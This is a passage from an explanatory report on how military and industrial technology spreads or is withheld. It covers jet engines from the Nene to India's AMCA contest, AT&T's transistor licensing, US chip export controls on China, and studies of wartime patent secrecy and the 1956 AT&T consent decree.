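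The estimate came from a Conservative minister who was attacking the previous government, and he did not explain how anyone had measured the lead. It also assumes that the Soviets would otherwise have made little progress. Wigg suggested that they might have developed captured German aircraft instead, and Emanuel Shinwell, a Labour minister at the time of the sale, had argued that they could have got the information elsewhere. Low answered that they had in fact got it from the Nenes, and would not have used the engine if they had had a better one. He was probably right, but that doesn't show how long the Soviets would have taken by another route. Meanwhile, as Low conceded, Britain had developed other kinds of engine.

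Other buyers got much less from the Nene. Argentina fitted it to the Pulqui II fighter, which never went beyond prototypes, although its designer, Kurt Tank, had created some of Germany's best wartime aircraft. Sirrs's *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* counts Argentina, Egypt and India as early examples of countries that tried to build their own jet fighters and ran into trouble. A modern engine was enough for the Soviet Union because it already had a large aircraft industry.

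### Why engines became harder to copy

The easiest way to get more power from a jet engine is to run it hotter, and the turbine blades limit how hot it can run. In a modern fighter engine the gas is hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy, with passages inside that carry cooler air out through tiny holes in the surface. Someone who takes the engine apart can measure the holes and analyse the alloy. But they cannot tell from the finished blade how quickly the metal cooled in the mould, how many blades the factory scrapped, or how the inspectors knew which ones to scrap.

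Small errors in making a jet engine are dangerous. Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) cites an engineering estimate that a variation of a tenth of a millimetre between a rotating part and its surroundings can seriously affect an engine. Their interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019) mentions other tiny mistakes that can be catastrophic, such as impurities in a cast blade, cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter, and too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld. Low reliability is also less tolerable than it was in the 1940s. Their follow-up article, *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat 2019), points out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine.

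*China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) reports that newer engines have electronic controls, which Western manufacturers introduced in the 1980s, and discs with built-in blades, which save weight. The rest of the aircraft has also become more complicated. According to Gilli and Gilli, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million.

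Slater could memorise the design of a spinning frame, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and a defector from a project that large knows only a fraction of it. Much of the engineers' knowledge is also tacit, as in nuclear weapons design, and a team that stops practising can lose it.

A copyist may also lack the tools. During the Cold War, Soviet spies obtained information about the quiet propellers on American submarines, but Gilli and Gilli report that Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. A country can sometimes buy tools it cannot make, as the Soviet Union did in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold it suitable machines in breach of export controls.

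### The battleship and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli argue that all this has made copying advanced weapons much harder than it was a century ago. A copyist needs what they call absorptive capacity, meaning its own laboratories, factories, test equipment and experienced staff. It must also get the original maker's knowledge before the weapon becomes obsolete. They think both were easy for an industrial power before the First World War and are hard now, even with hacking and global trade. They test the argument by comparing two rising powers. Germany copied the British battleship *Dreadnought*, whose speed and large guns made older battleships obsolete, and China tried to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter.

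| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Copyist's experience | Little more than a decade of building advanced warships | Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s |
| Access to foreign technology | Limited, and the navy often ignored it | Purchases, licences, foreign experts and some 50 terabytes of stolen data |
| Result | Comparable ships in three to five years | The J-20, in service in 2017 but still inferior in 2019 |

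Germany succeeded despite opposition from its own admirals. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, opposed bigger ships because they cost too much and obstructed German research on turbines. By 1910–11, German companies could still make modern turbines without foreign partners. Krupp, the steelmaker, produced six-inch armour that worked about as well as a British rival's eight-inch armour. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

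China had far more money and information. Its hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, and it obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. But it could not make the engine it intended for its J-20 fighter. It spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and in 2015 the J-20 engine exploded in a ground test. The first J-20s used Russian engines, and later ones used an older Chinese design with too little power. China had similar trouble with the J-11, its version of a Russian fighter it had built under licence. At one point the J-11's Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Russian original.

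Gilli and Gilli add that copying saved China little money. They quote estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent. Those figures imply a larger saving of 16 to 30 per cent, though the J-20 was the worse aircraft.

A larger weakness of the comparison is that the two countries were so different. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, with better steel and chemicals than Britain had, while China in the 1990s was poor and its aircraft industry was decades behind. Some of the difference in speed must come from the countries rather than the era. Gilli and Gilli also time the two cases differently. They stress that China had been working on its fighter for 20 years, but they time Germany from the *Dreadnought*'s launch. China fielded the J-20 twelve years after the F-22 entered service, which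 is still much longer than Germany's three to five.

The political scientist Robert Farley raises other objections in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*. He argues that the *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, and that Japan and the United States had thought of such a ship first but built theirs more slowly. He suggests that precision-guided weapons, which China has mastered, would be a fairer modern comparison. He also thinks the article neglects export controls and the legal arms trade, in which sellers help buyers manufacture weapons. Michael Horowitz, whom the article quotes among scholars who thought military hardware was easy to copy, wrote a reply with Shahryar Pasandideh in the journal that published the article. It appeared with a response from Gilli and Gilli as *Correspondence* (2019).

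Gilli and Gilli also support their argument with an official American study of restarting production of the F-22, which had ended in 2011. The estimated cost was about $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 more aircraft. But much of the cost of such a restart goes to tools, suppliers and replacements for outdated parts, so the estimate is only weak evidence that the Americans had forgotten how to make the aircraft.

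The Nene fits their general argument fairly well. In 1946 a capable industry with sample engines to study needed about three years to copy the best jet engine in the world. China had better access to foreign engines from the 1970s onwards and was still struggling in 2019.

### China's engines after 2019

China made more progress in the next few years than most readers of Gilli and Gilli would have expected. By about 2021 it was equipping new J-20s with an improved Chinese engine, the WS-10C, instead of Russian ones. In 2023 a J-20 flew with two WS-15s, the more powerful engines originally intended for it. So by 2026 China could make engines for its own advanced fighters and no longer needed Russia's.

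The quality of those engines is much less clear. China does not publish how long they run between overhauls or how often they fail, and flying at an air show or in a parade is not much of a test. *Powering Proliferation*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, describes engine-making as expertise that the established producers built up over decades. Airliners are a stricter test than fighters because airlines need engines that run for thousands of hours without major repair. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran. In 2025 the US government suspended exports of these engines to China for several weeks during a trade dispute. China was developing its own replacement but still depended on the imported engine.

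Copying an aircraft also does not teach a country how best to use it. According to a US Air Force analysis reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), Chinese experts attribute American success to advanced technology, when it came mainly from combining stealth aircraft with other forces. The Air Force has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

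The evidence suggests that a lack of know-how kept China dependent on foreign engines for decades, which was valuable to the countries that sold them. But it did not permanently stop China from making its own, because China was willing to spend billions on engines that failed.

### Two sellers compete for India

India has also spent decades on the problem. Its government laboratory for jet engines, the Gas Turbine Research Establishment, began work on a fighter engine in the 1980s but never produced one powerful enough for a frontline fighter. Hindustan Aeronautics, a state-owned company, has made Russian fighter engines under licence for many years, but India did not learn how to design its own from this work. India now wants a foreign company to help it develop an engine for later versions of its planned stealth fighter, the AMCA, and to share the technology. The first AMCAs will probably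 use an American engine from GE.

*Rolls-Royce, Safran vie for India's next-generation fighter engine* (Pasricha, 2026) reports that two companies are competing for the work. Safran has proposed developing the engine with the government laboratory and describes its offer as "a complete transfer of technologies". Rolls-Royce offered full technology transfer earlier in 2026 and said that India would own the intellectual property. On 14 August, Rolls-Royce announced a partnership with Reliance, one of India's largest companies, according to *Reliance and Rolls-Royce join hands to develop AMCA engine* (Rana, 2026). The two companies said they would explore building an engine complex in India that would cover everything from design and testing to production and support.

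Safran already had a partner in India. *HAL and Safran agree to co-develop Aravalli engine for helicopters* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Safran's helicopter engine business and Hindustan Aeronautics agreed that month to develop a new military engine together. The contest for the fighter engine was still open in early December, when Ben Mellor, Britain's acting high commissioner in India, said in an interview that the Rolls-Royce bid offered more technology transfer than its rivals and an earlier first flight (Hindustan Times, *Rolls-Royce, Reliance AMCA engine bid offers more technology transfer*, 2026). The British government had refused in 1946 to sell the manufacturing rights to its jet engines at any price, but eighty years later its envoy was promoting how much know-how a British company would share.

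The rivalry helps to explain these terms. If Rolls-Royce were the only possible partner, it could offer finished engines or a limited licence and keep India as a customer. But if it refuses to share its technology now, Safran might win the contract, and India would get the technology anyway. Safran faces the same risk, so each company has a reason to offer more than it would without a rival, as the theory of competing licensors predicts.

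There are other reasons besides rivalry. India is a friendly country with a large market, and its government would help to pay for a new engine. India wants an engine with about 120 kilonewtons of thrust, while Safran's current fighter engine, the M88, produces about 75. The winner would gain experience developing a more powerful engine, partly with Indian money, rather than only giving away technology it already had.

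It is harder to know whether the offers include the deepest know-how, such as how to cast turbine blades that last. Full transfer could mean anything from a complete set of drawings to years of working side by side in the foundry and on the test stand. Owning the new engine's intellectual property would let India modify and export the engine, but its engineers would still have to learn to make the blades. Safran has said that Indian engineers would work on skills needed for future engines, which is more promising than an offer of documents. Such work could matter a great deal in the long run, judging by the Chinese steel plants that received Soviet training as well as machines.

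Engine companies have cooperated without sharing everything. GE and Snecma, a French company now part of Safran, wanted to build an airliner engine using the core of a bomber engine, its hottest and most valuable part. In 1972 the US government stopped GE from sharing the core. Presidents Nixon and Pompidou settled the dispute in 1973, under terms that had GE make the core and Snecma make other parts. The resulting engine, the CFM56, became one of the best-selling jet engines ever.

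India can check for a similar division of labour by asking who will make the core and where. It would be a good sign if the contract required Indian staff to design parts of the core, cast the blades in India and investigate failures themselves. Even then, they would need years of practice, and by the end of it their partner would probably have started on a better engine.

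## Case history: semiconductors

In 1952 AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, taught dozens of other companies how to make the transistor, its most valuable invention. Seventy years later the US government was trying to keep China from getting advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, and the skills to run those machines. A buyer who gets only the chips stays dependent on the supplier for much longer than one who learns how to make them.

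### Why AT&T shared the transistor

A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current. Vacuum tubes did this before, but they were large and often burned out. Three physicists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research company, made the first transistor in December 1947.

AT&T had less to lose by sharing the transistor than most inventors would. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) reports that AT&T controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities, and a company that made radios or hearing aids could not take that business away. AT&T would also be a major user of transistors, so it stood to gain if other companies improved them. Jack Morton of Bell Labs argued for sharing for this reason, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*.

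AT&T also faced an antitrust suit, which the government filed in January 1949 to separate the company from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. High licence fees would have drawn attention to AT&T's market power. According to PBS, Mervin Kelly, the head of Bell Labs, wanted to show that the company shared its inventions willingly.

The armed forces wanted some secrecy, but they also wanted transistors in their equipment and more than one supplier. Bell Labs held its first transistor symposium in September 1951 for military users and their contractors. Kelly told them he hoped engineers would explore uses for the transistor "particularly in military projects", according to SMECC's *1951 Transistor Symposium*.

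These motives are hard to rank. The Bell Labs memos that stress learning from others date from about ten years later, when the engineers knew how well licensing had turned out. AT&T had also routinely licensed its patents before the government sued, so the lawsuit probably explains the generous terms better than it explains the decision to license.

Secrecy would not have lasted long anyway. EEJournal recounts that RCA, the radio and television company, began replicating the transistor as soon as Bell Labs announced it in 1948, and tried to design around the patents. RCA eventually took a licence, but by November 1952 it was running a symposium for its own licensees.

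### The licence and the course

About 300 scientists and engineers attended the 1951 symposium. They learned what a transistor could do, but Bell charged $25,000 to explain how to build one, according to PBS's *Sharing the Technology*. AT&T thus got around the problem Arrow described, that buyers cannot value information until they have it, by demonstrating the results before selling the method.

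The $25,000 was a non-refundable advance on royalties, worth about $245,000 in 2021 money. The royalty was 5 per cent of the transistor's selling price, so the advance covered a licensee's first $500,000 of sales. AT&T cut the rate to 2 per cent in 1953. It charged no royalty on transistors used in hearing aids, in memory of Alexander Graham Bell's work with the deaf.

AT&T sold its licensees know-how along with the legal right. In April 1952 the licensees sent more than 100 people to a nine-day course, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory. The lecturers explained a method of purifying germanium, the material used in early transistors, that Bell Labs had kept secret for almost two years. Counts of the companies vary, but Bell's own history, quoted by EEJournal, gives 26 American and 14 foreign ones. Philips and Siemens both took licences that April.

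Texas Instruments, then a small maker of equipment for oil exploration, bought a licence and hired Gordon Teal, a Bell Labs scientist. In 1954 it sold the first commercial silicon transistors and supplied the transistors for the first American pocket radio. Centralab, a maker of electronic parts, sent an engineer, Jack Kilby, to the course. Kilby later moved to Texas Instruments, where in 1958 he built an integrated circuit, which puts several components on one piece of semiconductor.

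Masaru Ibuka, whose struggling Tokyo company later became Sony, heard about the transistor licences on a visit to the United States in 1952. His partner Akio Morita travelled to New York the next year, according to EBSCO's *Morita Licenses Transistor Technology*. Their 1957 pocket radio sold more than 1.5 million units.

Those famous successes do not show how much the licensing mattered. Nagler and colleagues tried to measure its effect by counting later patents that cited Bell's transistor patents. They compared this count with citations to other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1952. Citations to the transistor patents jumped after the licensing began, and young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. The 1953 royalty cut produced no further rise.

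Inventors at companies that had attended the course increased their patenting most, relative to their earlier activity. But most of the extra patents came from people who had not attended, so the knowledge or the assurance of a licence also reached outsiders. The transistor was an unusual invention, and interest in it might have surged in 1952 even without the licensing. The study's second method partly addresses this objection by comparing fields that the licensing affected differently, using the same patents.

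### How the 1956 decree came about

The lawsuit continued while AT&T was teaching its licensees. During the Korean War the Defense Department asked for a delay, because Western Electric and Bell Labs were doing important military work. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, AT&T lobbied his administration to drop the case. Attorney General Herbert Brownell met AT&T's chief lawyer privately at a West Virginia resort and suggested the company look for practices it could give up without real injury. The defence secretary then urged a settlement in a letter based on material from AT&T.

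In January 1956 the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric, which was its main goal. In return it had to license its existing patents to nearly all American companies free of charge, and its future patents for reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service and government work. A congressional committee later criticised the settlement as too lenient.

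Nagler and colleagues think it is unclear whether sharing the transistor helped AT&T in court. The company lost little by giving up patent income compared with what it would have lost by giving up its factories. The decree also kept AT&T, a potentially dominant competitor, out of the open market for transistors. Economists have since used the decree to measure how compulsory licensing affects later inventions.

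### Staff who left to compete

Licensees soon had the same problem as Bell Labs, because people who had learned the process could take it elsewhere. Harper North, who directed semiconductor research at Hughes Aircraft, left in 1954 to form Pacific Semiconductors, EEJournal reports. William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, left Bell Labs and started a company in California in 1956. The next year eight of his staff left and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, two of the eight, left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, and another Fairchild manager, Jerry Sanders, founded AMD in 1969.

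Semiconductor firms in California could not hold on to their engineers the way Britain had tried to hold on to its artisans, because the state's courts generally refused to enforce contracts that barred an employee from joining a competitor. Patent licences were also cheap, so a few engineers with the right experience and a wealthy backer could start a serious rival.

### Intel and its second source

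Buyers spread the technology too. The armed forces and large companies often insisted on a second supplier for a chip, in case a fire or a bad batch halted supplies from the first. IBM required one when it chose an Intel processor for its 1981 personal computer, and in 1982 Intel and AMD signed an agreement to make each other's products.

By 1985 customers had far more reason to stay with Intel, because they owned a lot of software that ran only on its processors. Intel licensed its new 80386 only to IBM and reassured buyers by making the chip in several of its own factories. Compaq launched a computer with the new chip in 1986 without waiting for a second supplier. AMD took Intel to arbitration in 1987, in a dispute that lasted until 1995. Meanwhile, AMD worked out how to make its own version of the chip, which it released in 1991.

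This is close to what Farrell and Gallini's model predicts. Intel licensed AMD while customers were deciding whether to commit and stopped once they had. The earlier licence did Intel lasting harm, because it gave AMD experience and a legal foothold in Intel's market. But refusing the next licence gave Intel more than five years with little direct competition.

### Licensing to Japan and Taiwan

The Japanese government used access to its market to obtain American technology. In the 1960s, Texas Instruments asked to open a wholly owned factory in Japan. The government gave it permission in 1968 only after it accepted a joint venture with Sony and agreed to license its patents to Japanese competitors. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in world chip sales, and Intel had given up memory chips, its original main product. The licences helped, but the Japanese companies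 also had patient lenders and government-backed joint research, and they made fewer defective chips.

In 1976 RCA licensed an ageing manufacturing process that it hardly needed any more to a Taiwanese government research institute, and trained about forty Taiwanese engineers in its American plants. Some of them later helped to run Taiwan's chip companies. One of those companies, TSMC, grew out of the institute in 1987, with technology and money from Philips. The engineers RCA had trained went on improving their skills after it left the chip business.

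### Why so few companies remain at the frontier

Around 2001, roughly two dozen companies could make the most advanced processors. Twenty years later, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing to do so, although anyone can learn the physics from textbooks and journals.

Practice is much of the reason so few companies can make advanced chips. Making one takes more than a thousand steps. If each of a thousand steps worked 99.9 per cent of the time, and a single failure ruined the chip, only about 37 per cent of chips would survive. If each step worked 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent would survive. Engineers find the causes of the remaining failures by making enormous numbers of chips and studying the bad ones. TSMC makes chips for many other companies and does not sell its own designs, so competing designers such as Nvidia and AMD can both use it. Their combined orders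 give TSMC more practice than any one of them could get by making only its own chips.

A rival can gain some of that experience by hiring people who have it. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, joined Samsung in 2011, and Samsung soon narrowed TSMC's lead. In 2017 he moved to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which began making a much more advanced generation of chips two years later. Both companies already had factories and thousands of engineers for him to direct, so his career is poor evidence of what an expert could do for a company starting from scratch.

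The other barrier is money. An advanced plant cost around $1 billion in the mid-1990s and about $20 billion in the early 2020s. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over AMD's factories, had the know-how to make the next generation of chips. It gave up on them in 2018 because too few customers would have paid for them and it stood to lose money.

### The machine that only ASML sells

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the shortest wavelength in commercial use. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a machine costs around $250 million, and the largest weigh 180 tons. Each machine produces the light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second,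 then focuses it with mirrors that take months to make.

Researchers in Japan and the United States demonstrated extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 1980s, and American government laboratories developed it further with money from Intel and other chipmakers. The US government let ASML join that work in 1999 but kept out its Japanese competitor Nikon. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but manufacturers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. By then ASML had spent billions of euros, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC had bought shares in the company to help pay for the research.

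ASML depends on thousands of suppliers, and some of their parts are about as hard to copy as the whole machine. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. Anyone trying to copy the machine would therefore have to master several technologies at once. The American technology in the machine also gives the American government a legal means of controlling a Dutch product.

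### Controls on sales to China

In 2018 the US government began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. In 2019 the United States restricted American companies' sales to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The next year it extended the restrictions to foreign chips made with American technology, so TSMC had to stop making Huawei's processors.

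In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to advanced AI chips, the machines for making them, and Americans who helped Chinese plants make them. The aims included holding back Chinese AI and supercomputing, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The Netherlands and Japan added restrictions on machines in 2023. Their cooperation was essential, since exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the European Union, Japan and Singapore had risen after the United States imposed earlier controls alone.

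| What the seller supplies | What the buyer can do with it | What the buyer still lacks | Position for China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run AI models until the chips wear out or become outdated | The next generation of chips | Newest AI chips banned, some older ones approved |
| Time on chips in another country | Run AI models while the contract lasts | The chips themselves | New American checks on data centres abroad |
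| Machines | Make chips for many years | Spare parts, servicing and some of the skill | No EUV machines, but some older types on sale |
| Process know-how | Make better chips and train others | Machines and capital | Americans need a licence to help advanced plants |

The rules on chips have changed most often. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made slower versions for China to stay within the limits. The Trump administration stopped sales of one of these, the H20, in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 per cent.

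Chinese demand then became uncertain. Beijing discouraged companies from buying American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning a cap on imports, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. A government that expects another ban has good reason to protect its own chipmakers from a temporary surge in better imports.

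### Chips that reached China anyway

Like Babbage's textile machinery, chips are small and valuable enough to smuggle, but they can also be used from another country. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented Chinese customers computing power on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it also diverted chips to China.

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports the official chronology, in which the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites the next month. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department did not put the company and six affiliates on its trade blacklist until November 2026. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

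Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over the affair. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in an eleven-hour congressional hearing he admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known. On 16 November the government issued a rule that requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and certain other countries to identify their users. It also added licensing requirements for chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

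### What China can make

In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, the label for a generation of chips that TSMC had reached in 2018. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones and printed the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. By late 2025 SMIC had improved its process but had not matched the one TSMC introduced in 2020, so by this measure China was still at least five years behind. TSMC was by then starting to make chips two generations beyond its 2020 process.

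China has done better with AI chips that do not need the most advanced manufacturing process. CSIS cites a forecast that domestic companies would supply half the Chinese market in 2026. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of a chip that it compares to Nvidia's H20, though Nvidia had deliberately weakened the H20.

China is much further behind in lithography. It began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind below EUV, in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the rate at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. A machine that prints well in a test also has to run day and night for years. In October, *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) judged the Chinese model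 not yet ready for production.

China also has an EUV prototype. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers, working under false names, finished it in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. They used parts from old ASML machines bought through intermediaries. About a hundred recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while a camera filmed each desk. The machine produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for doing so was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

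People familiar with the project said it would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. They named optics as the main weakness, because China could not buy mirrors like Zeiss's. In October 2026 a Chinese startup showed a 15-watt EUV light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML needed about 250 watts before its customers could mass-produce chips. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was also cautious about China's progress.

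### Do the controls protect the lead or create competitors?

For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly preferred foreign ones, which were better. CSIS argues that the controls changed this by making foreign supply look unreliable. Demand for chipmaking equipment shifted in the same way. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. The new customers gave them the practice that toolmakers need to improve.

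The timing is consistent with the controls having contributed, but they were not the only cause. China had begun its largest programme of support for the chip industry in 2014, and public funding has reached an estimated $150 billion. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against judging the controls by anecdotes without asking what would have happened without them. Selling and teaching freely can also create rivals. China became a formidable competitor in solar panels and electric cars, and most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly now work for Chinese competitors.

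Chinese toolmakers' gains are also uneven. They have grown fastest in etching and thin-film deposition, where they now supply about 40 per cent of their home market, probably mostly for older kinds of chip. They have made far less progress in lithography, where the controls are strictest and the technology is hardest. So both sides of the argument can be right. The controls have kept China from the most advanced chips for several years while helping Chinese companies replace American suppliers of equipment that is easier to make.

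American companies bear part of the cost. Huang argues for selling on the grounds that foreign revenue pays for research and keeps the United States at the centre of the supply chain (summarised by the Internet Governance Project, 2026). ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a complete loss of the Chinese market and warns that research spending could fall. But CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading companies from 2017 onwards and found no substantial evidence of harm, though soaring demand for AI chips could have hidden some harm.

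### The machines already in China

In late 2026, the debate was mainly about older machines. China relies on 343 DUV machines for its advanced chips, by Chiu's count, and ASML sells parts and servicing for most of them. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling immersion DUV machines to China, and the Senate's version would also end the servicing.

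Chiu thinks foreign servicing helps China develop its own machines. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, thinks ending that servicing would help China more. Once ASML left, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the fleet, dismantle it part by part and collect operating data that ASML now keeps even from its customers. The engineer would rather let China keep buying a limited number of machines, so that its chipmakers have no reason to buy an inferior local product. Nikon's immersion machines are reportedly as good as ASML's, yet advanced plants still do not use them.

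The comparison with Nikon leaves out the Chinese government, which can order its chipmakers to buy Chinese machines and has reportedly done so for other equipment. China is already taking ASML machines apart, but a working fleet and its data would be much more useful to a copyist than second-hand parts. Whether a ban on servicing would work depends largely on how long Chinese engineers could keep the machines running on their own. If production fell quickly, the United States would gain several years, but if the engineers kept the machines running, they would learn a great deal from the repairs.

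ASML agrees that the bill would speed up Chinese development, as its finance chief told reporters in October (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The company expected about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it would probably oppose the bill in any case.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*). Even if Congress passes it, the White House could decline to enforce the toughest parts (Reiners, 2026, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*). The Dutch trade minister has told parliament that the Netherlands would ask for that and would consider countermeasures with the European Union (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

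## Natural experiments with forced secrecy and forced licensing

In every case history, we see only one outcome. China will either keep ASML's servicing or lose it, so nobody will be able to compare the two. The Soviet Union bought the Nene jet engine, and we can only guess how long it would have taken to develop a comparable engine without it. AT&T taught other companies to make transistors, but interest in transistors might have surged even if it hadn't.

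Wars, court settlements and diplomatic quarrels have sometimes forced secrecy or openness on some inventions and left similar ones alone. A randomized experiment would measure the effect of secrecy better, but no government would agree to keep a random half of inventions secret, so economists compare how these two groups changed. Suppose inventors file 10 patents a year building on each group beforehand. Afterwards they file 16 a year building on the inventions that a court has opened and 13 on the others. The rise of 3 in the second group reflects other causes, such as a boom, so the court's order accounts for only 3 of the 6 extra patents in the first group. This assumes that patents building on the two groups would otherwise have risen by the same amount, which is doubtful if someone picked the inventions for their importance.

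### Eleven thousand secret inventions

In July 1940, soon after France fell, Congress let the US Patent Office order secrecy for any invention whose disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The inventor got no patent while the order lasted, could not appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions including radar, ciphers and synthetic rubber. Most orders stayed in force until 30 November 1945, when the office cancelled all but a few hundred.

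Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced 6,353 of these inventions that were later patented. He first compared firms by the share of their wartime applications in a field that the office had made secret. After allowing for prewar patenting, a firm with all of its applications made secret was about 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in each five-year period up to 1960 than a firm with almost none made secret. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of the effect. Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped filing. Gross suspects that they stopped inventing, because large firms could have switched to trade secrets more easily, yet their patenting changed less.

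The orders also kept products off the market. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles and looked for them in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. About one in ten of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949. Some firms also had trouble abroad. The British authorities, for example, threatened to cancel National Cash Register's rights to an invention unless the company pursued its application, which the American order forbade.

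The office cancelled most of the secrecy orders at the same time, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. Among firms without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent, relative to ordinary patents from the same field and year. The gap came from citing patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-up work rather than prevented it permanently. Government contractors suffered no measurable loss. They could get permission to show secret inventions to trusted suppliers, which suggests that sharing within a closed circle avoids some of the harm to later invention.

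The policy also seems to have kept people from writing about the inventions. Gross tracked 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles and found that those from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only after the secrecy orders ended. This is weak evidence about espionage, since spies would not publish what they learned.

Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret inventions more than one and a half times as often as typical inventions of the same field and year. Comparing inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods avoids this selection problem only if officials applied the same standards throughout the war. Gross found little sign that the standards changed, although officials ordered secrecy for about 25 per cent of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1945. He also notes that the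 fields with the most secrecy orders kept growing quickly after the war, so the total loss of invention may have been small.

### Opening Bell's patents

The 1956 settlement that made AT&T license its existing patents free of charge covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) matched 4,533 of the older ones with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, field and number of early citations. In the five years after the settlement, other companies cited the AT&T patents about 1,000 times more than the comparison group implied, an increase of 17 per cent. Citations rose by 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors and by about 6 per cent among large, old companies.

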